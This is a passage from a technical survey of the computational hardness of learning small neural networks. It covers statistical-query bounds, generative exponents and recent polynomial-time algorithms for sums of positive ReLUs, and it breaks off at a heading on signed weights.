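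*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general obstacle found by Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes. Suppose any two functions in a finite class differ at almost every input. A single noiseless example then identifies the target, so a query can reveal one bit of the target's position in a list of the class. About log₂ N such queries, with a coarse tolerance, are enough to identify the target among N functions. Each query may take exponential time to evaluate, but SQ bounds concern only the number of queries. The hidden-plane networks form such a class, so no bound on the number of general queries can show that they are hard to learn. Chen and colleagues avoided the obstacle by using two-hidden-layer networks that agree with one another on a substantial share of inputs.

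Most methods with provable guarantees for small networks, including tensor decomposition and noisy gradient descent, use only averages over the examples, so a statistical query (SQ) lower bound rules them all out. The known exceptions, such as Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction, exploit exact algebraic relations between individual examples.

Like the earlier hardness results, these bounds apply only to the hardest target in a class. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the full data cannot learn every ReLU network of width O(d) in polynomially many steps, because some of these networks compute parities.

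Stochastic gradient descent uses individual examples, so it falls outside the SQ model. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that it can imitate any polynomial-time learner, including Gaussian elimination, when run on a specially designed network. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional lower bound for stochastic gradient descent on every architecture would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

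## Networks with few hidden directions, 2018 to 2026

The hidden-plane networks on which correlational learners fail depend on only two directions of a Gaussian input. Two directions in d dimensions are described by about 2d unknown numbers, and exhaustive search can find them from order d examples. Order d examples are also enough for exhaustive search with any other fixed number of hidden directions. For many such targets, theorists have worked out how many more examples a fast algorithm needs. The number is usually a fixed power of d, so a fast algorithm can usually learn these targets if it has more data.

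### The committee machine

Statistical physicists studied one such target, the committee machine, in the early 1990s. It has k hidden neurons that each output 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of their sum:

y = sign[sign(w₁·x) + … + sign(w_k·x)].

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, compared the best possible predictor with a fast algorithm. The network's weights are random, and the learner knows their distribution but not their values. The best predictor is the Bayesian average over all possible networks, which takes exponential time to compute. A formula from the physics of disordered magnets gives its error in the limit where d grows and n/d stays fixed. Aubin and colleagues proved this formula under one technical assumption.

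The fast algorithm is *approximate message passing* (AMP). It keeps an estimate of every weight and of that estimate's uncertainty, and repeats four steps:

1. For each example, compute every neuron's weighted sum from the current estimates. Subtract a correction for the influence that this same example had on the estimates in the previous round.
2. Use the label to work out how far off each sum is likely to be.
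3. For each input coordinate, multiply these discrepancies by the coordinate's value and add them up over all examples. The result acts as a noisy measurement of the k weights attached to that coordinate.
4. Combine the measurement with the known distribution of the weights to get new estimates and uncertainties.

For fixed k, each round of AMP takes order nd operations. When d is large, a small recursion for the overlaps between the estimated and true weight vectors predicts the error after every round, so theorists can calculate where AMP succeeds without running it.

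For a network with two neurons, d inputs and weights of 1 or −1, perfect prediction is possible from 1.54d examples, but approximate message passing (AMP) needs 1.99d. For d = 10,000, that is 15,400 and 19,900 examples. No method could succeed with fewer than about 13,300, because there are 20,000 unknown bits and each label (1, 0 or −1) carries at most 1.5 bits. With Gaussian weights the gap disappears, and both the best predictor and AMP begin to tell the two neurons apart at 2.04d examples.

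Wide networks have a much larger gap. The error here is half the average squared difference between label and prediction, so always predicting 0 gives 0.5. With many neurons and Gaussian weights, the best possible error stays on a plateau near 0.28 until n reaches 7.65dk, then drops abruptly and later falls as 1.25dk/n. On the plateau all the estimated neurons are identical, so the learner has in effect found only the sum of the weight vectors. AMP stays there for every n of order dk, and Aubin and colleagues concluded from an expansion for large k that it cannot reach the best error before n is of order dk². For d = 10,000 and k = 100, good prediction is possible from about 7.7 million examples, but AMP needs on the order of 100 million.

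Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm does better than AMP here. Gradient-based and spectral methods did not beat it in the comparable models that physicists had studied by 2018. But the conjecture fails for some problems without noise. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, give the example of phase retrieval, where the learner must recover a vector w from the sizes |w·x|. When the labels are exact, lattice reduction needs no more examples than exhaustive search.

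### One hidden direction

In a *single-index model* the label depends on one direction only, y = g(w·x), possibly with noise. The vector w has length 1, so z = w·x is a standard Gaussian variable. How hard it is to find w depends on the shape of g, which the Hermite polynomials describe:

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The *information exponent* (IE) is the lowest degree p ≥ 1 for which the average E[y He_p(z)] is not zero. It is 1 for tanh(z), 2 for z² and 3 for He₃(z). Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath showed in 2021 that the exponent determines how much data gradient descent needs if it uses each example only once.

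A random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden direction w. The average gradient's component along w is proportional to the overlap raised to the power IE − 1, so it starts at about d^(−(IE−1)/2). Averaging over n examples leaves noise of order 1/√n in every direction, so this signal exceeds the noise once n is of order d^(IE−1). For He₃, which has IE = 3, at d = 1,000, the overlap is about 0.03, the signal is about 0.001, and one-pass gradient descent needs about 1,000,000 examples.

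Some correlational (CSQ) learners can do better. For two random directions w and w′, the functions He_p(w·x) and He_p(w′·x), scaled to have an average square of 1, have a correlation of (w·w′)^p, or about d^(−p/2). By the standard argument for nearly uncorrelated functions, a learner with polynomially many queries then needs about d^(p/2) examples. This gives CSQ learners a lower bound of d^(IE/2), which is about 32,000 for He₃ at d = 1,000. In 2023 Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani, Rong Ge and Jason Lee reached this rate with a form of gradient descent that averages the loss over random perturbations of the weights.

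### Transforming the labels

For He₃, a learner can do better still by using the labels nonlinearly. The cubic z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z > 2, and is below −2 only when z < −2. A learner can therefore keep the examples with |y| > 2, about 4.6% of the total, multiply each input by the sign of its label, and average the results. The average has a component of about 2.4 along w and only noise in every other direction. Starting with 1,000 examples at d = 1,000, its direction has an overlap of about 0.45 with w, and with 10,000 examples the overlap is about 0.85. Ordinary methods can then refine the estimate.

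Correlational queries miss this information because the average of yz is exactly zero. The average of y³z is 324.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, found that ordinary gradient descent on squared error transforms the labels by itself if it uses the same examples twice. The first step adds a multiple of y_i x_i to a neuron's weights for every example i. When the neuron processes example i again, its weighted sum contains an extra term proportional to y_i|x_i|², and |x_i|² is close to d for every Gaussian input. The second gradient therefore contains y_i σ′(z_i + c y_i), a nonlinear function of the label, where z_i is the neuron's old weighted sum and c is a constant. One-pass training does not transform the labels this way because the extra term is missing on a fresh example.

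They simulated this at d = 5,000 with batches of 15,000 examples and a network with a single ReLU. With He₃ as the target, two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with w, while the network learned nothing when trained on a fresh batch at every step. Their theorem assumes a smooth activation and also covers targets with several hidden directions. With n proportional to d, two steps find every hidden direction v for which some polynomial F makes the average of F(y)(v·x) nonzero. This result refuted a conjecture by Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz that reusing data could lower the requirement only to the CSQ rate.

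Both kinds of training failed on He₄ in the simulations. He₄ is an even function, so w and −w give the same labels, and no transformation of the label correlates with z. A transformed label can still correlate with z² − 1. For He₄ the average of y(z² − 1) is zero, but the average of y²(z² − 1) is 192. A learner can therefore average y²(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In practice the learner would clip very large labels. Gradient descent can use the same signal, but it starts from a random direction whose overlap with w is about 1/√d. Each step multiplies that overlap by a constant factor, so gradient descent needs order log d steps. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proved that networks trained with reused batches learn every polynomial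 of one direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

### The generative exponent

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues asked how much such transformations can lower the information exponent. The *generative exponent* (GE) is the smallest information exponent that any transformation T(y) of the label can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree p at which the average of He_p(z), given the label, is nonzero for some labels. It never exceeds the information exponent.

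Damian and colleagues proved that statistical query (SQ) learners need order d^(GE/2) examples if they make polynomially many queries, and at least order d in any case. Low-degree polynomial tests have the same limit. A fast algorithm matches both bounds:

1. Choose a suitable transformation T, and average T(y) times the Hermite tensor of x of order GE. The expected result is a multiple of w⊗w⊗…⊗w.
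2. Set two of the tensor's indices equal and sum over them. Since w has length 1, this removes two factors of w and keeps the rest.
3. Repeat until a vector or a matrix remains. Its expected value is a multiple of w or of wwᵀ, which gives an estimate of w.

The table shows what the exponents imply at d = 1,000, with all constants set to one and logarithms ignored.

| Label y | IE | GE | One-pass gradient descent | CSQ bound | SQ bound |
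|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| He₃ = z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 10^9 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 10^9 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| z times independent Gaussian noise | infinite | 2 | Fails | Fails | 1,000 |

In the last row, the average label is zero at every input, so correlational queries give no information, but the average squared label is z². Polynomials always have a generative exponent of 1 or 2, so for a single direction they have no gap beyond constants and logarithms. A gap that grows with d requires an exponent of at least 3. Damian and colleagues constructed smooth, bounded functions with every possible exponent, and these functions keep their exponent when the labels contain Gaussian noise.

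As with phase retrieval, the lower bounds do not rule out lattice methods when the labels are exact.

### Training a network at the SQ rate

The algorithm with the Hermite tensor is not a neural network. For generative exponents above 2, the best earlier guarantee for gradient training, from Lee, Oko and colleagues, was about d^(GE−1) examples. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?*, lowered this to d^(GE/2), or d if that is larger, up to logarithmic factors. Their method trains about log d neurons, each starting from a random direction:

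1. Draw a fresh batch of examples.
2. Make many noisy copies of each neuron. Each copy's weight vector is d^(−1/4) times the current one plus a random vector of length 1, rescaled to length 1.
3. Compute the gradient for every copy with a modified loss, so that a nonlinear function of the label multiplies the input. The activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree GE, which removes noise from lower degrees.
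4. Average the gradients over the examples and the copies. The copies point in nearly perpendicular directions, so most of their noise cancels while the signal survives.
5. Move the neuron's weights along the average, rescale them and repeat. Order log d rounds are enough.

The number of copies is of order d^((GE+1)/2), up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is about d^(GE+1/2). One can also think of the copies as neurons that share their gradients in a much wider network.

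Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the method on the target z²e^(−z²), which has exponent 4. They varied d from 37 to 122 and n from about 36,000 to 270,000, and plotted on logarithmic scales the combinations that gave equal accuracy. The lines had slopes close to 2, as the theory predicts. This is evidence that the method scales better than the d³ of one-pass gradient descent, although d varied only by a factor of about three. The experiment doesn't test whether transforming the labels helps, because the target's information exponent is also 4 and the CSQ bound is therefore also d².

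The method also needs fewer examples when the weights are sparse. If only m coordinates of w are nonzero, and m is well below √d, about m^GE examples are enough. With d = 10,000, m = 20 and GE = 3, that is 8,000 examples instead of a million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A matching lower bound shows that SQ learners cannot do much better.

Unlike ordinary training, this procedure requires the user to know the exponent in advance, and its general version uses a specially designed random loss. For polynomial targets, the standard squared loss with reused batches is enough. A 2026 revision of the paper suggests that a wide enough network with ordinary random starting weights might not need new perturbations at every step, but this is unproven.

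### Several hidden directions

When the label depends on r directions, the learner may find them in stages. For example, if y = z₁ + z₁z₂, the average of yx points along the first direction. Once the learner knows z₁, it can compute z₂ = y/z₁ − 1, which makes the second direction easy to find too.

*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extended the generative exponent to this setting. At each stage, the learner treats the coordinates it has already found as part of the label. A stage's difficulty is the lowest degree at which the remaining directions can be detected from this extended label. The *generative leap*, k*, is the difficulty of the hardest stage. Low-degree tests need about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger, and a spectral algorithm succeeds with the same power of d.

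The algorithm doesn't need to know the target's form. It compares pairs of examples, giving more weight to pairs with similar labels, and builds a d × d matrix from products of their Hermite tensors. Its leading eigenvectors reveal the next hidden directions. The algorithm leaves out the pairing of each example with itself because including those terms would raise the number of examples needed from d^(k*/2) to d^((2k*−1)/3), or from one million to ten million at d = 1,000 and k* = 4.

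| Target with r hidden directions | Generative leap | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian parity, sign(z₁z₂…z_r) | r | d^(r/2), for r ≥ 2 |
| Intersection of halfspaces | at most 2 | order d |
| Polynomial | at most 2 | order d |
| Fixed ReLU network of any depth, with biases | at most 2 | order d |

The last row is consistent with the lower bound of d^(Ω(k)) examples for hidden-plane networks with k ReLUs, because that bound applies only to correlational queries. Doubling the input of a hidden-plane network doubles its output, so large labels tend to come from inputs with large components in the plane. If the learner weights every example by y², the average squared coordinate is 2 along each direction in the plane and 1 along every other direction, whatever k is. The learner can therefore recover the plane from order d examples by computing the two leading eigenvectors of the weighted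 average of xxᵀ.

The constants hidden in "order d" can be very large. Damian, Lee and Bruna give the example

y = z₁² + … + z_(r−1)² + sign(z₁z₂…z_r).

The learner can quickly find the space spanned by the first r − 1 directions from the sum of squares. But rotating the axes within that space doesn't change the sum, and the learner needs the right axes to use the sign term. Damian, Lee and Bruna expect finding them to take a number of examples exponential in r, so the total would be at least d times an exponential in r. For networks with many hidden directions, the exponential factor may matter more than the power of d.

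A network can learn many of these targets with fairly standard training. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how networks with one hidden layer learn polynomials of a fixed number of directions. They train the input weights first, then the output weights on separate data. Early in training, each neuron's weights evolve almost as in power iteration on a matrix of label-weighted inputs. Too few steps leave noise in the weights, while too many turn all the neurons towards the strongest direction. With an intermediate number of steps, the neurons cover the whole hidden space, and about d examples and d² operations are enough, up to factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of d. The theorem excludes targets whose directions become visible only in stages.

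### Are large exponents fine-tuned?

Many familiar targets have a generative exponent of at most 2, so the harder targets, with higher exponents, may be mathematical curiosities. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that, apart from parity and similar functions, these harder targets are usually fine-tuned, and that small changes make them easy to learn.

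The target z²e^(−z²) is an example of fine-tuning. Every label below the maximum can come from two values of z², one smaller than 1 and one larger. Their contributions to the average of z² − 1 given the label cancel exactly, which hides the degree-2 signal. If the target is z²e^(−cz²) for any positive c other than 1, the contributions no longer cancel for every label, and the exponent drops from 4 to 2.

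Damian, Lee and Bruna proved that, for any fixed nonconstant function of r hidden coordinates, replacing the coordinates with linear combinations of themselves gives a generative leap of at most 2, except for a set of combinations of measure zero.

This supports the objection, but only in the limit of large d. A small change δ typically creates a degree-2 signal of order δ, and using that signal takes on the order of d/δ² examples. With c = 1.01, that is about 10,000d, up to a constant. The exponent-4 method needs about d² examples, which is fewer when d is below roughly 10,000. A target close to a hard one can therefore remain hard in practice even though its exponent is 2.

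The result about linear combinations formally covers Gaussian parity too, since parity's exponent of r requires exactly perpendicular directions. But random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular without any tuning. For a parity of three random directions at d = 1,000, the overlaps are about 0.03 and produce a linear signal of the same order. Using that signal would take order d² examples, or a million, while the degree-3 signal needs only about d^1.5, or 32,000. The slight overlaps don't make the problem easier, so parity is a natural exception to the objection.

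### Noise and width

Defilippis and colleagues looked for gaps that do not depend on fine-tuning, and found them in even functions with a generative exponent of 2. They add strong noise to the labels:

y = √λ σ(w·x) + ξ,

where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The *noise sensitivity exponent* β is the smallest whole number for which the average of σ(z)^β (z² − 1) is not zero. It is 1 for σ(z) = z² and 2 for He₄, by the calculation with squared labels above. Every even polynomial of degree below 20 that isn't constant has β of at most 2. Larger values exist but usually require fine-tuning.

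As λ tends to zero, exhaustive search finds a direction correlated with w from order 1/λ examples per input dimension. AMP needs order λ^(−β). The difference arises as follows:

1. Exhaustive search can test a candidate direction v by correlating the labels with σ(v·x). For the right candidate, this signal is of order √λ, so detecting it takes order 1/λ examples per dimension.
2. A fast method starts without a good candidate. It has to rely on the correlation between a transformed label T(y) and z² − 1.
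3. The average of T(y) given z is a power series in √λ σ(z). All powers below β are uncorrelated with z² − 1, so the first useful term is of order λ^(β/2).
4. The number of examples grows as one over the square of the signal, which gives λ^(−β).

For He₄ at λ = 0.01, the two scales are 100 examples per dimension for exhaustive search and 10,000 for AMP, or 100,000 and 10 million examples at d = 1,000. Constants narrow this gap considerably. If He₄ is scaled to have variance 1, the formula that Defilippis and colleagues use for AMP's threshold gives at most about 330 examples per dimension at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.0001 it gives about 3 million, compared with a scale of 10,000 for exhaustive search. Unlike the gaps from a large generative exponent, this one doesn't widen as d grows, because both requirements are proportional to d.

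The same exponent appears in wide networks even when the noise is weak. Consider a sum of k neurons with random weight vectors and equal output weights, scaled so that the label's variance stays fixed. For any one neuron, the other k − 1 contribute a nearly Gaussian random term, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/k. Putting λ = 1/k into the earlier result suggests that order dk examples are enough in principle and that AMP needs order dk^β. Defilippis and colleagues proved the AMP rate for even activations. With He₄ as the activation and k = 100, the two scales are 100d and 10,000d examples.

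For other activations, their argument uses non-rigorous methods from physics and assumes that all neurons play equivalent roles. AMP can then often find the sum of the weight vectors early, as in the committee machine, and the hard part is telling the neurons apart. In principle, about dk examples are enough to do this. AMP can do it with order dk examples if β = 1. If β is larger, AMP fails whenever n is of smaller order than dk^1.5, and whether the true threshold is dk^β remains open. This agrees with the gap that Aubin and colleagues found for sign neurons.

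For a ReLU, the average of max(0, z)(z² − 1) is about 0.4, so β is 1. The theory therefore predicts that a wide sum of ReLUs with random weight vectors and equal output weights has no gap that widens with k. The prediction doesn't cover output weights of both signs or weight vectors that nearly coincide.

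## Learning sums of ReLUs, 2020 to October 2026

Random weight vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, which makes it fairly easy to tell the neurons apart. Arbitrary weight vectors may nearly coincide, or some may be combinations of the others. The target is still a sum of ReLUs without biases,

f(x) = β₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + β_k max(0, w_k·x),

with standard Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length 1. Exhaustive search can learn any such sum from polynomially many examples. Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka called it "a major open question" whether some algorithm can do so in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, even for simple sums of ReLUs. In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, gave such an algorithm for positive output weights β_i. For output weights of both signs,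 the question is still open.

### Earlier algorithms for positive weights

The 2020 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues starts by averaging y(xxᵀ − I) over the examples, where I is the identity matrix. In expectation, this average is a multiple of Σ β_i w_i w_iᵀ. Because the output weights β_i are positive, the terms cannot cancel, so the k leading eigenvectors span a space that nearly contains every weight vector with a substantial output weight. The algorithm then tries candidate networks whose weight vectors lie in this space. Each candidate has k weight vectors with k coordinates each, or k² numbers, so a fine enough grid has (k/ε)^(O(k²)) points.

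Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane shortened the search for the hidden weight vectors in the same year. They used higher-degree moments to find polynomials that are almost zero at every hidden weight vector. A quasi-polynomial number of candidate vectors covers all the points where these polynomials are almost zero. In 2025 they approximated the target's Hermite expansion without searching for the neurons. A ReLU's squared Hermite coefficients fall only as p^(−5/2) with the degree p, so a small error requires a degree that is polynomial in 1/ε. The computing time for their estimates grows exponentially with the degree.

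| Algorithm for positive weights | Running time | Factor at k = 10 | Factor at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)) | 10^200 | 10^920 |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020 | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(log² k)) | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2025 | poly(d, k) · 2^(poly(1/ε)) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026 | poly(d, k, 1/ε) | none | none |

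The last two columns show the superpolynomial factor at ε = 0.1, using natural logarithms and setting constants to one. The third row uses just 1/ε for the unspecified polynomial in the exponent, and even then halving ε squares the factor.

The two algorithms by Diakonikolas and Kane also output large predictors. One returns a sum of quasi-polynomially many ReLUs, and the other returns a compressed polynomial of high degree. The known bounds on the time to evaluate either predictor on a new input are superpolynomial too.

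### Finding rough directions

The October 2026 algorithm works in four stages:

1. Remove the linear part of the labels.
2. Produce a list of vectors that includes a rough approximation to every important weight vector.
3. Refine the list, test its members and discard the superfluous ones, and repeat until the remaining vectors are accurate.
4. Fit the output weights by least squares.

The first stage uses the identity max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The average of yx is g = ½ Σ β_i w_i, which the learner can estimate directly, and

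y − g·x = ½ Σ β_i |w_i·x|.

The right-hand side stays the same if any w_i changes sign, so the algorithm only has to find each weight vector up to sign. It can also ignore neurons with output weights below √ε/(4k), because when all β_i are at most 1, omitting these neurons adds less than ε to the squared error in total.

The second stage starts from the even Hermite moments. For every p, the average of y times the Hermite tensor of order 2p + 2 is a multiple of

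Σ β_i w_i⊗w_i⊗…⊗w_i, with 2p + 2 factors of w_i in each term.

The tensor methods of the 2010s decomposed sums like this one directly, which required well-conditioned weight vectors. The new algorithm instead draws a random probe vector u and multiplies the tensor by it along all but two indices. This leaves a d × d matrix, which up to a constant is

M(u) = Σ β_i |w_i·u|^(2p) w_i w_iᵀ.

The exponent magnifies small differences in overlap. Suppose there are 100 neurons with equal output weights, and the probe's overlap with w₁ is 20% larger than with each of the others. For 2p = 40, the first neuron's coefficient is about 1,470 times as large as any other, so it makes up 94% of the total. For 2p = 60, its share is 99.8%. The leading eigenvector of M(u) then points almost exactly along w₁.

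Neurons whose weight vectors are close to w₁ have almost the same overlap with u, so the exponent does not suppress them. But they pull the eigenvector in the same direction as w₁ does, so the method needs no minimum angle between weight vectors.

Each probe favours at most one group of neurons, but a random probe favours any given important neuron with probability at least one over a polynomial in k/ε. The algorithm therefore draws polynomially many probes and lists the leading eigenvector for each. With high probability, every important weight vector or its negative has a correlation of at least 0.99 with some vector in the list, which puts them within about 8 degrees of each other. The other vectors in the list may be useless, and the algorithm cannot yet identify the good ones.

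### Keeping the estimates cheap

To suppress the other neurons, p has to grow in proportion to log(k/ε). At d = 100 and p = 20, the full moment tensor would have 10^84 entries. The algorithm never writes it down. The k tensors w_i⊗…⊗w_i of order p span at most k dimensions, and a technique from the 2025 work of Diakonikolas and Kane finds this small space one order at a time:

1. Start with a basis of at most k tensors of order r − 1.
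2. Append one more index to each, which gives a space of at most kd dimensions.
3. Estimate the kd × kd matrix of order-2r moments in this space from fresh examples.
4. Keep its k leading eigenvectors as the basis for order r.

With d = 100 and k = 10, each matrix has a million entries, whatever the order. At the end, the algorithm needs only the projection of each probe onto the basis and a k × k × d × d array of moments, which also has a million entries.

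The number of examples needed for the estimates depends on the choice of probe. A natural first choice is a random unit vector in the k-dimensional space of the weight vectors. Its overlap with each w_i is about 1/√k, so the terms of M(u) shrink like k^(−p), which is 10^(−40) for k = 100 and p = 20. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that such probes work with a quasi-polynomial number of examples.

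Longer probes increase the signal, but they can increase the estimation error even more. Part of the error in a moment tensor may resemble the identity matrix, for example. Multiplying the identity by a real Gaussian vector u along both indices gives u·u, which is about d. The algorithm uses complex probes u = a + ib instead, where a and b are independent Gaussian vectors and i is the imaginary unit. Now

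u·u = |a|² − |b|² + 2i a·b,

and the two large terms nearly cancel. At d = 10,000, the typical size of u·u falls from 10,000 to about 280. The signal does not cancel, because |w·u|² = (w·a)² + (w·b)² for every real weight vector w.

The advantage of complex probes over real ones grows with the order p. When both are scaled so that the average squared signal from any weight vector is 1, the squared response of a real probe to the worst error of unit size averages at least d^(p/2)/(2p)^p for even p, which is about 24,000 at d = 10,000 and p = 4. For a complex probe, this average never exceeds 1. The remaining variance in the algorithm's estimates grows as 2^(O(p)), which is polynomial in k/ε because p is proportional to log(k/ε).

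The theorem settles a question of principle, but its polynomial is so large that the algorithm is not yet practical. The proof relies on a probe whose overlap with the favoured neuron is larger by a factor of 1 + ξ, with ξ at most 1/300. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, p is then more than 2,000. The proof's lower bound on the chance of drawing a good probe is also tiny. Taken literally, it means that the number of probes needed is k/λ raised to a power of about 49 billion, where λ is the smallest output weight that the search must detect. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that they chose some constants smaller than necessary, so a more careful analysis could lower these figures.

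### Refining, testing and pruning

Computing an accurate eigenvector from the start would again take quasi-polynomial time, so the third stage improves the rough vectors in rounds by repeating the rough search on modified data.

The refinement step takes a candidate direction v and accepts each example with probability exp(−(γ^(−2) − 1)(v·x)²/2), where γ is a small number. This keeps a fraction γ of the examples, mostly those with v·x close to zero. The algorithm then stretches the accepted inputs along v so that they follow a standard Gaussian distribution again. The labels are exactly a new sum of ReLUs of the stretched inputs, in which each w_i keeps its part perpendicular to v and its part along v is multiplied by γ. The rough search on these examples finds approximately the direction in which v must turn to reach w_i.

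Suppose v is 8 degrees from w_i and γ is 0.01. The perpendicular part of w_i has length 0.14 and the remaining part along v has length 0.01, so the new weight vector is only about 4 degrees from the ideal turning direction. If v is only 1 degree from w_i, the same γ gives a vector that is 30 degrees off. Higher accuracy therefore requires a smaller γ, which in turn requires more examples.

The useful directions in the list are unknown, so the algorithm moves v a small step along each listed direction and along its opposite. It does this three times in succession. The list becomes much longer, but for every important neuron i it now contains a vector whose angle to w_i is smaller by a constant factor.

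*Test.* For a candidate v and an even degree q, the average of y times the Hermite polynomial of degree q in v·x gives, after division by a known constant,

Σ β_i cos^q θ_i,

where θ_i is the angle between v and w_i, up to sign. All the terms are positive, so the sum can be large only if v is close to some weight vector. With q = 1,000, a neuron at 0.05 radians contributes 0.29 β_i and one at 0.15 radians contributes 0.00001 β_i. The high degree costs little here because the test involves a single known direction.

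*Prune.* Many of the vectors that pass may approximate the same neuron. The algorithm goes through them and keeps a vector only if it is more than about twice the test radius from every vector already kept. Two vectors near the same w_i are also near each other, so at most k remain. Pruning may remove a neuron's best approximation, but it leaves another vector within about three times the test radius of the neuron. The three refining steps shrink the angles enough to make up for this.

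Each round reduces the largest angle by a constant factor, so O(log(k/ε)) rounds are enough. Without pruning, the list would grow by a polynomial factor each round and reach quasi-polynomial length.

In the last stage, the algorithm solves a convex problem to fit the weights α_j of the remaining vectors v_j. The predictor is g·x + ½ Σ α_j |v_j·x|, with at most k absolute values. It is quick to evaluate, but it is improper because its linear part need not match the absolute-value terms as it would in a sum of k ReLUs.

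One v_j may represent several hidden neurons. If two weight vectors are 0.01 degrees apart, the algorithm replaces both with one vector that has their combined output weight, and the prediction hardly changes. The lower bound of Bakshi and colleagues for nearly dependent weight vectors is for recovering the weights, so it does not apply to this algorithm, which only has to predict.

### Noise and misspecified targets

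The same algorithm works when the labels contain independent noise, using resources polynomial in the noise level. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026), a second paper from October 2026, proves more about imperfect labels. It also combines compressed Hermite moments with repeated refinement, and it fixes the scale by requiring the output weights to sum to at most 1.

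One of Zheng's two main theorems assumes only that the average label at each input equals f(x) and that the average square of the noise is at most σ². The noise may depend on the input and may occasionally be very large. The learner predicts f with a squared error of at most ε. The numbers of examples and exact arithmetic operations are each at most (1 + σ²) times a polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The output is a positive ReLU network with at most k + min(k, d) neurons, which is 20 neurons for k = 10 and d = 100.

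To handle large noise, Zheng caps the Hermite factor that multiplies each label, but not the label itself. The noise averages to zero at every input and the capped factor does not depend on the label, so the noise still adds no bias. The cap does distort the contribution of f, but a high enough cap makes this distortion as small as desired.

The other main theorem also covers labels whose average g(x) is not a sum of k positive ReLUs. Let V be the variance of the labels around g, and let A be the smallest squared distance between g and a network in the class. With high probability, the risk of Zheng's predictor is at most

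V + C k³ log^(9/2)(2k/ε) A + ε,

where C is a constant. The predictor is again a positive ReLU network, now with order k log(2/ε) neurons. The noise V enters without any extra factor, as it must in the risk of every predictor, but the misspecification A has a large one. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.8 million if C is 1. Every network in the class has an average square of at most 1/2, so the guarantee says little unless A is below about 3 × 10^(−7). For a single ReLU with any bias, Guo and Vijayaraghavan had reached a constant factor.

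Still, the proof overcomes an obstacle that kept the tensor method of Janzamin and colleagues from working. Their bound on the distortion of the tensor contained a factor of about d^1.5 for Gaussian inputs. Because different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, Zheng can show that the distortion of a suitably scaled Hermite tensor, measured over all its entries together, is at most the size of the approximation error for any d.

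This does not give Barron's rates in polynomial time. Under Barron's theorem, A falls like 1/k as the number of neurons k grows, but it is multiplied by k³, so the product grows roughly like k². The class is also much narrower than Barron's, because a sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients and no biases is always convex and never negative.

### Where the proofs use positive weights

If all output weights are positive, the average label is Σ β_i/√(2π), or about 0.4 times the total output weight. A learner can therefore read off the scale of the problem from the labels. With both signs, large weights can hide behind small labels. Consider

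1,000 max(0, w₁·x) − 1,000 max(0, w₂·x),

where the two weight vectors are 0.001 radians apart. The average label is zero and its typical size is only 0.7. If the pruning step replaces both vectors with one, their absolute-value parts cancel in the fit, although the true difference between these parts has a typical size of 0.5. The linear part is all that remains. The algorithm would have to keep the vectors apart even though they almost coincide.

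The moments can also cancel. In the hidden-plane networks, whose output signs alternate, all moments below degree k/2 are zero. For k = 16, the test sum Σ β_i cos^q θ_i is zero for q = 2, 4 and 6, even if v equals one of the hidden weight vectors. The compression step also fails for large k, because it builds its basis from the lowest order upwards. The early rounds would contain only noise, and the step would discard directions needed later.

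More computing time would not make the method work for signed weights. Every quantity it estimates from the labels is an average of the label times a function of the input, so it is a correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that known CSQ lower bounds therefore rule out a direct extension to such weights.

### Signed weights

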